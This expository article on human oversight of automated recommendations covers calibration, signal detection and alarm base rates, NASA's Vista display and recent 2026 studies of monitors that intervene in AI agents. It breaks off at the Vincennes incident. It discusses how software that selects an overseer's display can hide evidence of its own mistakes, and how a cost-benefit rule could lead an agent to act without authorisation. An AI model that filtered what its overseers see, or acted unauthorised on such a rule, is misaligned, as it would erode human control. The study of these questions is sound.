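# Human oversight of automated decisions through ranked, uncertain recommendations under time pressure

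## What a human overseer does with a machine's ranked recommendations

Human oversight of automated decisions means that a person watches an automated system and steps in when its output looks wrong or dangerous. Many such systems leave the final decision to this person, the operator, and show a list of possible explanations or actions ranked by probability, expected benefit or urgency, usually with an indication of confidence beside each. The operator accepts one, rejects them all or investigates further. Psychologists and engineers studied this arrangement in cockpits and control rooms long before modern AI. It now appears again in AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer and pause for a person to approve some of the steps.

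Suppose an operator is monitoring a spacecraft's air supply. Cabin pressure is falling, and a display lists three possible faults: a leaking valve (60%), a blocked valve (30%) and a broken pressure sensor (10%). Each needs a different repair. The operator has about fifty seconds before the pressure leaves its safe range, and opening the readings that would identify the fault takes twenty seconds. NASA's Mission Control had a display of roughly this kind, called Vista, in the 1990s.

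The operator has several jobs that are easy to confuse. One is to judge what is wrong in the cabin, given the gauges and yesterday's work on the valve. Another is to judge the machine's advice by estimating how often the display is right in similar cases. A person can be good at one and poor at the other. For example, a veteran engineer may know valves thoroughly but not know that the software misreads them after maintenance.

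The operator must also decide whether to spend time checking. If the percentages are right, acting at once on the top item leads to the wrong repair 40% of the time. A check that settled the question would remove that risk but take twenty seconds, so it is worth making when 0.4 times the harm from a wrong repair exceeds the harm from the delay. If the top item were at 98%, the multiplier would be 0.02, and the same operator with the same time available might sensibly skip the check. Skipping a check is therefore not always a failure of oversight, but it is one when the operator does it out of habit or fatigue, or when the percentages are wrong.

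People find this decision hard even with more time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two sets of 41 student answers, which is under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, and afterwards called that approach ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades, or on the kinds of answer where they thought the AI was weak. The study consisted of four small workshops about how the work felt and what interface would help, so it is poor evidence of how many errors such people catch.

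### Four places where automation can help

How much of the operator's work the machine has already done varies a great deal. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed the classification that most later research uses. It divides the functions a machine can take over into four stages, which roughly follow the steps by which a person handles information:

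- *Gathering information* (information acquisition). Sensors sample the cabin pressure, and the display highlights the reading that has changed.
- *Analysing it* (information analysis). Software works out that a leak is the likeliest explanation.
- *Choosing* (decision and action selection). The display recommends closing the valve and ordering a particular repair.
- *Acting* (action implementation). The software closes the valve.

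Automation can do a little or nearly everything at each stage of a decision. A ranked list of possible faults is part of the analysis stage, while a ranked list of actions is part of the choosing stage. Designers therefore distinguish a situation display, which shows what the machine has inferred about the world, from a recommendation display, which recommends an answer or action to the operator.

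Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared aids that automated different amounts of a task. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which nine different malfunctions could occur. Each malfunction turned on an alarm light and started a clock. The student then had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected subsystem by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. A control group had no aid. A second group had an aid that gave only a diagnosis, a third had one that also listed actions, and a fourth had one that also carried out those actions once the student confirmed. Students could verify most diagnoses by clicking on two to four readings, each of which stayed on the screen for ten seconds.

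The three aids improved performance and lowered workload to a degree that depended on how much they automated. Students with the most automated aid had trouble when it failed and they had to return to manual work. But the tendency to follow the aid uncritically appeared with all three and did not increase with the level of automation.

That last result does not fit all the other findings in the field. Manzey and colleagues also describe a 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman on military command decisions, in which wrong advice did the most damage when the aid recommended one specific best decision. By contrast, in a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, people whose aid would act by itself unless they vetoed it spent more time cross-checking. But their veto had a fixed time limit, so the groups worked under different time pressure, and practice effects further confounded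 the comparison. These experiments do not establish that people stay critical when given a diagnosis but not when given a recommendation.

### Trust in the number, trust in the alarm

The calculation of whether to check assumed that a fault marked 60% turns out to be the real one about 60% of the time. This agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated outcomes occur is called *calibration*. Even if the display is calibrated, the top item in the list above will be wrong in about 40% of such cases. Calibration also doesn't make a display useful. A system that gave every fault its long-run average frequency, whatever the gauges showed, would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone find the leak. The three percentages in the example also add up to 100, which leaves no probability for a fault the designers never put on the list.

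*Automation bias* is following an automated cue instead of checking the evidence. It produces errors of commission, where the operator acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where the operator misses something because the machine did not flag it. In two 2008 studies that Manzey and colleagues review, both using a simulated life-support system, 21% of participants in one and 75% in the other followed a false diagnosis. These figures are too far apart to give a general rate. Most of the participants who followed the false diagnosis had not looked at the readings that would have exposed it, and few of those who had looked at all of these readings made the mistake. The bias was stronger among people who had never seen the aid fail during training.

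Failing to check the evidence is only part of the problem. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found signs that some operators open the readings that contradict a recommendation and discount them, while others open them without taking them in, which the paper compares to looking without seeing. Putting the evidence one click closer should help operators who would otherwise not check it, but it does much less for those who look at the right gauge with their minds already made up.

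Trusting an alarm involves two separate habits. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* is staying at ease when it is silent. Someone with a smoke detector above the toaster may have almost no compliance and complete reliance, ignoring nearly every alarm but feeling safe when there is none. False alarms most directly affect compliance, while missed events most directly affect reliance. In ranked lists, taking the top item resembles compliance, and assuming that the fault must be somewhere on the list resembles reliance. *Alarm fatigue* is a slower or rarer response to alarms after many that needed no action. Most of the evidence on it comes from hospitals.

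### Telling skill from suspicion

An operator who rejects every recommendation catches all of the machine's errors. So a count of errors caught cannot show by itself whether the operator can tell good advice from bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for any task of picking real events out of noise, separates the two matters. Let the event be a wrong recommendation. The hit rate H is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of correct recommendations that the operator also rejects. Then

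d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. The *sensitivity* d' measures how well the operator tells wrong advice from right, separately from any tendency to say yes or no. The *criterion* c measures that tendency, which is how much evidence the operator needs before saying "this is wrong". A negative c means the operator needs little evidence.

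A balanced operator with H = 0.84 and F = 0.16 has a Z(H) of 0.99 and a Z(F) of −0.99, so d' is 1.99 and c is 0. A more suspicious colleague with H = 0.93 and F = 0.31 has a Z(H) of 1.48 and a Z(F) of −0.50, so d' is 1.97 and c is −0.49. The suspicious operator catches more errors but is no better at recognising them. They reject recommendations more readily, so they also throw out nearly twice as many good ones.

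Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose it errs in 10 of every 100 recommendations. The table adds two other approaches, accepting every recommendation and using the criterion that gives a person with the same sensitivity the fewest total mistakes. That criterion is a c of about 1.1 if the evidence follows the usual model of two normal distributions with equal variance.

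| Way of working | Wrong advice caught (of 10) | Good advice rejected (of 90) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Fewest mistakes, c ≈ 1.1 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| Balanced, c ≈ 0 | 8.4 | 14.4 | 16.0 |
| Suspicious, c ≈ −0.5 | 9.3 | 27.9 | 28.6 |

The balanced operator makes more mistakes than someone who accepts every recommendation. The operator with the fewest mistakes lets more than half of the machine's errors through. Both results follow from the machine being right nine times in ten and from counting a missed error and a needless rejection as equally bad, not from carelessness. If a missed error is nine times as bad as a needless rejection, the balanced criterion becomes the best one. The suspicious operator catches 0.9 more errors than the balanced one but rejects 13.5 more good recommendations, and so does better only if a missed error is more than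 fifteen times as bad. People who complain that overseers accept too much advice must have some such ratio in mind, but they seldom state it.

### When the event is rare

The same arithmetic applies to the machine's own alarms, with worse results. An alarm for an event that occurs in 1 of 1,000 cases might sound in 95% of the cases where the event occurs and 5% of the cases where it does not. Out of 100,000 cases, the event occurs in 100, and the alarm sounds for 95 of them. The other 99,900 cases produce 4,995 false alarms. The operator hears 5,090 alarms, of which about 1.9% are correct.

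That share is the *positive predictive value*. With p for the proportion of cases in which the event occurs (the base rate), and with H and F now describing the alarm, it is

pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

People told that an alarm is "95% accurate" tend to think each alarm is 95% likely to be real. A calibrated display would show the actual probability, which can be as low as 2% when real events are rare.

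Raising the hit rate hardly improves a detector's positive predictive value. With a 5% false-alarm rate, even a detector that caught every event would have a positive predictive value of only 2%, because ordinary cases are so numerous that they set off nearly all the alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the value to about 49%. Designers often cannot do that without missing more events, because lowering the false-alarm rate also lowers the hit rate unless the detector gets better at telling events from ordinary cases.

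Only 5 of the 94,910 cases in which this alarm stays silent hide a real event, and only about one in 54 alarms signals one. An operator can sensibly learn from this to trust the silence (high reliance) and respond less to alarms (low compliance), so what looks like alarm fatigue may partly be accurate learning. But an operator who stops responding will miss the 95 of every 100 real events that the alarm catches. More effort can't fix this if each alarm takes minutes to investigate and the next has already sounded.

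### Testing overseers by the errors they catch

Much of the current interest in these measures arises because laws and guidelines call for "effective" human oversight of AI, but it is unclear how to tell whether oversight is effective. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), wrote that merely including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, found that even standard remedies, such as training overseers or adding confidence scores to the output, have had inconsistent effects.

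Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that error detection should be central to oversight, because oversight can reduce risk only if people reliably notice wrong outputs. They propose using signal detection theory to measure whether people do. An evaluator would show overseers a mix of correct and incorrect outputs, record which ones they reject, and compute sensitivity and criterion as above. Measuring the two separately helps explain poor results. Low sensitivity suggests that the overseers lack information or the skill to interpret it. A badly placed criterion suggests that something is pushing them towards acceptance or rejection, such as a productivity target that rewards quick approval, and more training in the subject would do little to change that.

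*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. What they were told beforehand and the design of the task display both affected how well they caught errors.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker want the approach to cover unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. They acknowledge that this is difficult, because somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before an unfair hiring decision can be scored as an error, whereas a wrong diagnosis can be compared with the right one.

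An overseer can also catch an error and still fail to prevent harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity and judges it by whether harms become less likely and less severe. It too treats monitoring as signal detection, which can fail because the relevant cues are unavailable, because the overseer doesn't notice them, or because the overseer misinterprets them. After detecting an error, the overseer still needs the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention that is feasible at that moment. The spacecraft operator who realises at second forty-eight that the valve is blocked, not leaking, scores a hit in signal detection terms but still loses cabin pressure.

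Regulators could use a much cheaper checklist instead. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare such experiments with a checklist on which an auditor confirms that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. The checklist is quick, but an organisation can pass it even if its overseers catch no errors. Experiments can test whether overseers catch errors, but they need specialists, their results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and nobody knows how often to repeat them as the software and staff change. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two, with an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt.

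The experiments also have a base-rate problem. A test needs enough wrong outputs to measure how overseers respond to them, so evaluators will usually have to plant some. If one output in five is wrong in the test but only one in a hundred is wrong at work, a sensible overseer will be far more willing to reject outputs in the test. The hit rate measured there probably won't carry over to the job, although the sensitivity may.

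### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to interpret the output, remain aware of automation bias, override decisions and stop the system. The article does not yet apply. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The stated reasons for the delay include late technical standards.

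Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect them. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a woman whom a lender had turned down. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, maintained that it only supplied scores and that its clients made the decisions. The EU Court of Justice disagreed, ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the finding that a low score led banks to refuse "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reproduces the Court's reasoning that treating the score as mere preparation would let companies circumvent Article 22. The ruling concerned a score passed from one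 company to another, but its test is how heavily the recipient relies on the score. Article 22 covered the score even though a bank employee could have decided otherwise.

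## Vista: ranked faults and actions in NASA's Mission Control

The Space Shuttle changed its orbit by firing the two large engines, left and right, of its orbital maneuvering system. During each firing, or burn, flight controllers in Houston watched the pressures, temperatures and valve positions that the Shuttle transmitted. If something looked wrong partway through, they could let the burn continue, stop it, or redirect propellant to other engines (Horvitz and Barry, 1995, *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*). Continuing with a real engine fault could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle. Stopping before the Shuttle reached its target velocity could force it to ditch in the ocean or make it miss a chance to come home. Delaying the decision could also be harmful, since an expert estimated that the danger of an explosion changed as a burn continued through a propellant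 failure.

Experienced controllers found most faults easy to recognise when all the sensors worked. Faults were harder to diagnose during a burn in which an earlier failure had already disabled many of the main sensors. Barry, Horvitz and colleagues say in *Vista Goes Online* that this happened often. Controllers then had to reason from secondary readings and a general sense of which parts tend to fail. The existing screens gave little help. One crowded page showed the numbers for every engine, and controllers had to call up a separate table to see how a pressure had changed over time.

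The Vista project began in 1991. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions* (Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues, 1993) describes its first prototype, which listed the possible faults in two columns. One column ranked them by probability and the other by expected harm from delay, which is the probability of a fault multiplied by how much harm waiting would do if that fault were real. An unlikely fault that could wreck an engine within seconds might therefore rank last by probability but first by expected harm. Clicking on a fault in either column opened graphs of the relevant readings over time. The second version, Vista-II, went into service at Mission Control in 1993.

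### From telemetry to a recommended action

Throughout a burn, Vista-II repeatedly collected the latest sensor values and converted each into a category such as low, nominal or high. If any category had changed since the previous reading, the software recalculated the probability of every fault it covered.

It did this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each link carries probabilities. For example, a leak makes low tank pressure likely, which in turn makes a low reading likely. The software used Bayes' rule to work backwards from the readings to their causes. Vista-II ran one copy of the network for each engine.

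The networks treated a broken sensor as one more possible cause of an abnormal reading. Each helium tank had two pressure sensors, so a low reading on one and a normal reading on the other raised the probability that a sensor had failed. Two low readings made a problem with the tank more likely. Horvitz and Barry add that veteran controllers knew how particular sensors fail. Some produce a smooth wave, and others show a quantity rising when physics allows it only to fall. The team included knowledge of how sensors can fail in the networks.

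The screen showed the results as a bar chart of faults. As long as every fault was improbable, the controller saw only a summary with related faults grouped together. When any fault passed a set probability, the full list replaced the summary. The panels of engine data could also expand or shrink depending on what mattered for the decision. The controller could override these automatic choices at any time by calling up any display from a menu.

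A second chart ranked four actions: continue, stop, switch to a backup configuration for an engine failure, or switch to one for a propellant failure. To score an action, the software multiplied the probability of each fault by a rating of how good the action would be if that fault were real, then added up the results. The ratings came from surveys of all the flight controllers responsible for these burns, and Barry and colleagues describe them as the controllers' "gut feeling" about the right response. The software used different ratings depending on what the controller had entered about the burn, such as whether it was critical.

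Vista-II therefore showed the situation and the recommended actions on one screen. Its designers assumed that the controller would choose the action with the highest score. This is a natural assumption for an advisory tool, but it leaves open how a controller should exercise oversight when that action looks wrong.

### The freeze setting

Controllers could adjust two thresholds with sliders. The first set the fault probability at which the detailed list appeared, and the second set the probability at which the software stopped updating its probabilities and recommendations. The published screenshot shows them at 0.50 and 0.80, respectively.

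Freezing the display during an emergency kept an early diagnosis on screen. This was useful because some faults produce a clear pattern at first and then begin to resemble a different fault. A burst line, for example, might be recognizable for three seconds but look like something else once the tank has emptied. As Barry and colleagues describe it, the program fed only the current readings into the network at each cycle, so it had no memory of the order of events, and the freeze was a crude substitute.

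Freezing the list is risky because the early diagnosis may be wrong, and later readings that would have corrected it no longer change the list. If the 0.80 is calibrated, about one in five diagnoses at exactly that level will be mistaken. A second fault that develops after the freeze won't appear either. The ranking of actions is also frozen, even though the best response can change while the fault stays the same. A controller who knew about the setting could watch the raw readings or raise the threshold, but would have to remember during the burn that the freeze had stopped the bars moving and that the situation might still be changing. A network that modelled how faults develop over time would address the original problem more directly, but would require far more modelling.

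### When a harmless fault tops the list

The general rule behind the action list is to choose the action with the highest *expected utility*:

EU(A, t) = Σ p(H | E) u(A, H, t)

Here A is an action and t is the delay before the operator takes it. H now stands for a possible fault, not a hit rate, and p(H | E) is the probability of that fault given the evidence E. The utility u(A, H, t) measures how good the outcome would be if the operator took action A after delay t and the fault were H. The sum runs over all possible faults.

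An invented example shows why the second list matters. Suppose the readings leave two possibilities, a propellant failure with probability 0.35 and a harmless sensor fault with probability 0.65. The utilities, on a scale from 0 to 100, are as follows.

| Action | If propellant failure (0.35) | If sensor fault (0.65) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 100 | 65 |
| Stop | 80 | 60 | 67 |

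Stopping ranks higher, 67 to 65, even though the fault at the top of the list is harmless and nearly twice as likely as the dangerous one. An operator who read only the fault list could easily draw the wrong conclusion, even if the displayed probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

With these utilities, though, the two actions tie when the probability of propellant failure is one third, so an error of two percentage points in the estimate would be enough to reverse the advice. A plain ranked list would show "stop" above "continue" whether the gap was 2 points or 50. Vista-II's bars at least let the operator see a near-tie, when the operator's own knowledge is most likely to be worth more than the ranking.

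Delay can reverse the advice too. Suppose that in a real propellant failure each second of waiting lowers the value of stopping by 4 points, because the engine is already being damaged. After two seconds, stopping is worth 0.35 × 72 + 0.65 × 60, or 64.2, and continuing is now the better choice. The formula can account for delay, but Vista-II, as Barry and colleagues describe it, used fixed numbers for each kind of burn, so it captured urgency only through the settings the controller chose beforehand.

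### The value of showing more data

Horvitz and Barry argue that showing all the available data fails in an emergency because reading takes time and clutter causes mistakes. They wanted a way to calculate which readings were worth showing.

Their measure, the *expected value of revealed information* (EVRI), compares two decisions. The first is the one an expert would make from the data E already on the screen. The second is the one the same expert would make after also seeing some additional data e. The software then scores both decisions with its best probabilities, which use all the data it has received, displayed or not:

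EVRI = eu[A\*(E + e)] − eu[A\*(E)]

A\* is the action that looks best given the data in the brackets, and eu is its expected utility given the full data. Decision theorists usually calculate the value of information before a test's result is known. EVRI is simpler to calculate because the software already has the readings that the operator lacks.

In the invented burn, suppose the evidence for a propellant failure is a slow trend in tank pressure that the main screen omits. From the main screen alone, the chance of failure appears to be 0.10. Continuing then appears to be worth 90 and stopping 62, so the operator continues. But the full data puts the chance at 0.35, which makes continuing worth 65 and stopping 67. Showing the trend would lead the operator to stop, so revealing it is worth 2 points.

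Reading a graph takes time, however. If the delay lowers the result by 3 points whichever action follows, an operator who reads the trend and then stops ends up with 64, compared with 65 for one who never saw it. Showing the graph has a net value of −1, so by this calculation the software should leave it hidden.

Under this measure, data that wouldn't change the decision has a value of zero, however much it would reassure or worry the operator. True data can also have a negative value, even when reading it takes no time or effort. Suppose a broken sensor gives an alarming pressure reading, and the full data, which shows that the sensor is broken, puts the probability of propellant failure at only 0.10. If the display shows the reading without the evidence that the sensor is broken, the operator may put the probability at 0.40 and stop the burn. Given the full data, stopping is worth 62 and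 continuing 90, so showing the reading alone lowers the value of the decision by 28 points.

Finding the best screen would mean comparing every combination of readings, and the number of combinations quickly grows too large. Horvitz and Barry suggest shortcuts, such as testing one block of extra data at a time or keeping everything on the screen and colouring the most valuable readings. A prototype of Vista-III used the colouring method, and Horvitz and Barry expected NASA to certify that version for flight within a year.

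### Modelling the operator

EVRI assumes that the operator reasons as well as the best available model. Trainees don't, so Horvitz and Barry also defined an *expected value of displayed information* (EVDI), which replaces the ideal decision with a forecast of what this operator will do.

To make the forecast, the team asked people who trained flight controllers to describe how a trainee understands the engine. The trainers found it easiest to start from the expert network, delete the distinctions a beginner wouldn't know, and then adjust the remaining probabilities. The resulting network estimated what a trainee would believe after seeing certain readings. Predicting actions from those beliefs was harder. One version assumed that trainees choose the action that looks best to them, and a more cautious one assumed only that they are more likely to choose actions that look better.

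Suppose a trainee in the invented burn would continue 90% of the time without the trend graph but stop 60% of the time after seeing it. The graph then raises the expected outcome from 65.2 to 66.2. Before subtracting any loss from delay, it is worth 1 point to the trainee, half of what it is worth to an expert. Horvitz and Barry thought EVRI more suitable for live missions, where only experts made the decisions, and EVDI more promising for training. They also worried about how much work the operator models would take.

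Both measures are open to an objection that matters for any kind of oversight. The operator is there partly to catch the software's mistakes, but the software decides what the operator sees, using the same model that may be mistaken. In the example, the software calculates a 35% chance of propellant failure and hides the graph that would show the operator the trend. That saves 1 point if the 35% is right. If the model is wrong about the pattern and the real chance is 60%, continuing is worth 40 points and stopping is worth 72. A controller who saw the trend might recognise the error and stop. Hiding the graph would then lose those 32 points and save the 3 for reading it, a net loss of 29.

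The problem is worse in EVDI because the software predicts how the operator will respond and picks the screen most likely to produce the response it scores highest. An operator's agreement with the recommendation is therefore weak evidence that the recommendation was right. Gaube and colleagues make a related point about AI oversight in general, that the cues available to an overseer depend on which signals the system captures and displays.

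One good reply to this is that every display selects what to show, and the old page of numbers selected badly, so a fair comparison is with what people can absorb in a few seconds. Controllers could also open any display in Vista by hand, but they had to suspect a problem first, and a screen with nothing alarming on it gives them little reason to. Colouring important readings is safer than hiding unimportant ones because the rest stay in view. Another remedy is to show the evidence against the leading explanation as well as the evidence for it, as the US Navy's decision aid for air defence did in the same decade. Horvitz and Barry acknowledged that their models could be incomplete or inaccurate and wanted future versions to estimate how reliable their conclusions were. That would help with errors the designers could anticipate, but probably not with a fault missing from the network.

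### When a machine should act without being asked

Vista changed the screen without waiting for a request. Horvitz later generalised this behaviour into advice for software that shares a task with its user, which designers call mixed-initiative design. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) sets out twelve principles and illustrates them with LookOut, a program that read incoming email and offered to put meetings in the user's calendar.

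Several of the principles concern the decision to step in. The automation should offer something the user couldn't easily do by hand. It should allow for uncertainty about what the user wants and for where the user's attention is, weigh the benefits and harms of acting, and ask a question when the answer would settle an important doubt. Other principles limit the harm from wrong guesses. Users should be able to start or stop the service easily and correct its results. When unsure, the software should do less but do it correctly. For example, when an email suggested meeting "next week", LookOut opened the calendar to that week without guessing a day. The remaining principles are that the software should behave politely, remember recent exchanges and keep learning from the user.

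The principle about costs and benefits has a precise form. Let p be the probability that the user wants the service. Acting is better than doing nothing when the expected gain from a wanted action exceeds the expected loss from an unwanted one:

p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm

The benefit is how much better it is to act than to do nothing if the user wants the service. The harm is how much worse it is to act than to do nothing if the user doesn't. Solving for p gives the threshold:

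p\* = harm / (harm + benefit)

If an unwanted action does 10 points of harm and a wanted one brings 40 points of benefit, the threshold is 10/(10 + 40), or 0.2, so the software should act even when it is 75% likely that the user doesn't want it to. If the user is concentrating on something else and an interruption does twice the harm, the threshold rises to 0.33.

Suppose the system can ask first, and a question loses 2 points if the user isn't interested and gains 35 if they are, rather than 40, because they have to reply. Asking is then better than silence when the probability that the user is interested is above about 0.05, and acting is better than asking only above about 0.62. Adding this low-penalty question therefore triples the confidence required for the machine to act alone. LookOut used two thresholds of this kind and let users set them directly. It also waited before offering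 help, for a time that depended on the length of the message, because Horvitz had found that people wanted to finish reading first.

A hand-set threshold implies a judgement about how bad one kind of error is compared with another, even if the person who set it never thought about it. Vista-II's slider setting of 0.50 implies that showing the detailed fault list needlessly is exactly as bad as failing to show it when it matters. The freeze threshold of 0.80 implies that a wrong freeze is four times as bad as a missed one. It seems unlikely that many controllers would have chosen those ratios if asked directly.

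### The threshold in recent designs

Designers of AI assistants have returned to this calculation in the past year. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) follows the research from Horvitz's principles to later work on alerts that account for a person's attention, and calls it the closest earlier treatment of when an agent should interrupt. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) applies the same rule to programming agents, which can notify the developer, ask a question or draft some code, and should stay silent when none of these is worth the interruption.

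Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, split the probability in two. Their assistant estimates how likely it is that the user needs help and how likely the user is to accept an offer, and speaks only if the second number is high enough:

p(accept) ≥ cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + p(need) × cost of missed help)

With costs of 10 and 40, this gives the familiar 0.2 when the need is certain and 0.33 when the need is only 50% likely. The rule depends heavily on well-calibrated probabilities. When Fu and colleagues used a model's raw probabilities, a fixed threshold of 0.5 scored 81 on F1, while the threshold that varied with need scored 70. F1 combines the share of the assistant's offers that were welcome with the share of possible welcome offers that it made. After they trained and calibrated the model, the varying threshold scored higher. They list their constant costs as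 a limitation, since missing a chance to help does more harm near a deadline. The time-dependent utility in the Vista formula was meant to handle this problem.

The formula has a weakness when permission is involved. With a harm of 10 and a benefit of 990, the threshold falls to 1%, so an agent following the rule would act on about a 1% chance that the user wanted it to. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) therefore argues that a large enough benefit cannot make up for a lack of authorisation. Permission has to rule actions in or out before the calculation starts, and AI agents now ask their users for approval for this purpose.

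In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) apply the rule to software that monitors AI agents and intervenes when they seem likely to fail. They define r as the share of failing tasks that an intervention rescues and d as the share of successful tasks that it ruins. Intervening helps overall only if the agent's failure rate exceeds d/(r + d), which is Horvitz's threshold with the ruined tasks as harm and the rescued ones as benefit. Their monitor was good at predicting failure. Given one failing and one successful run, it would give the failing one the higher risk score about 94% of the time. Yet on a set of research questions, its interventions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%. On a household simulation where agents nearly always failed, interventions raised success by 2.8 percentage points at best. In a pilot test there, r was 12% and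 d was 56%, so intervention would help overall only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time, and it failed about 89% of the time.

A good estimate of risk may also be the wrong quantity to act on. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed AI agents' tasks up to a chosen point, then tried continuing, handing the task to an expert system and giving up. Among the situations with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and giving up in 48%. The risk score couldn't separate these cases, and recalibrating it didn't help, because calibration changes the scores without changing their order. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor on the value of handing over instead of the chance of failure, the average shortfall from the best available choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09. Vista's separate lists of faults and actions reflect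 the same distinction between estimating what is wrong and choosing what to do.

False alarms can cancel out all of a monitor's benefit. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, simulated robot arms whose monitor could stop a failing attempt and start again. Even a detector that spotted every failure immediately would do more harm than good if it interrupted more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. A real monitor interrupted 7.25%, while its break-even rate was 1.01%. These figures assume that one restart is weighted the same as ten typical successful attempts. Giving time more weight relative to restarts reduced the monitor's losses but did not remove them. In a condition where a third of attempts failed, one of the monitors produced a small net benefit.

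All three experiments left the decision to intervene to software. They show when an alarm is worth acting on, but not whether a person would judge that well.

### Tests with operators

Vista's developers published very little evidence on that question. Horvitz and colleagues report that the Propulsion Team at Mission Control reviewed the first prototype enthusiastically. Barry and colleagues write that the probabilities and utilities in Vista-II worked extremely well in rigorous tests, but they give no results. Horvitz and Barry say that the models of trainees' beliefs performed like real users at some level of training, and that experts and trainees liked the system. None of the three papers compares controllers working with and without Vista, gives their error rates or response times, or reports what they did when the top-ranked action was wrong.

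The controllers' enthusiasm is also hard to interpret because they supplied the utilities. A system built from their gut feelings would tend to recommend what they already thought right. Such a system could help a tired or new controller, but the controllers' approval is weak evidence of whether they would notice a bad recommendation.

A recent design from NASA's Ames Research Center again uses ranked faults, this time for crews too far from Earth to call Mission Control in an emergency. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) bases its main scenario on a false alarm aboard the International Space Station. On 14 January 2015, an alarm indicated a toxic ammonia leak, and the crew isolated themselves in the Russian segment. Controllers noticed that other signs of a leak were missing and traced the alarm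 to a faulty data unit.

In the new design, software ranks the explanations and looks for evidence that would separate them. It can ask the crew what they noticed before leaving the module or send in a robot to take a measurement. The software needs less permission to gather information than to change anything on the spacecraft. Changes require the crew's approval, except for safety responses that people have authorised in advance. When the crew report no haze or irritation, a real leak becomes less likely, but the module stays closed because a leak would be so dangerous. This is the same reasoning as in the invented burn, although Lopez-Francos and colleagues describe no expected-utility calculation. The software also keeps a permanent record of the evidence behind each change in the ranking, and it distinguishes a reading that found no ammonia from one that failed. Together, these would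 give a crew member who doubts the ranking more to check than Vista's bars did. Lopez-Francos and colleagues have so far demonstrated the system with a robot and a simulated ammonia reading, but have not measured whether it improves diagnoses.

Daphne-AT, a fault assistant for spacecraft life support, has been tested with people in two settings. In a virtual-reality study, twelve graduate students handled five faults with the assistant and five without it. Texas A&M Engineering reports that with the assistant they resolved more faults in less time and had a lower mental workload, but their awareness of the situation did not change significantly. The researchers then tested it in a NASA habitat on the ground with eight crews of four professionals, each staying 45 days, and it made no significant difference to how long the crews took. Daniel Selva, who led the work, attributes part of the difference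 between the two results to the professionals' greater training and experience. Speed and workload don't measure whether either group would have caught a wrong diagnosis, because a crew that accepted every suggestion could have done well on both.

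## Air defence and targeting: the Vincennes, the Navy's decision aid and the Patriot

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing about 290 people. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and recorded its measurements second by second, along with the buttons its operators pressed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared these recordings with the crew's testimony. The sensor data were accurate, but the operators' beliefs differed from what the system displayed, and the captain received a badly wrong description of the aircraft.

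### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

When the Airbus took off, the Vincennes had been firing on Iranian gunboats for about four minutes. One of its guns then jammed, and the ship heeled over in a full-rudder turn at 30 knots to aim another. Military and civil aircraft both used the airport at Bandar Abbas. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend. The US task force had instructions to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

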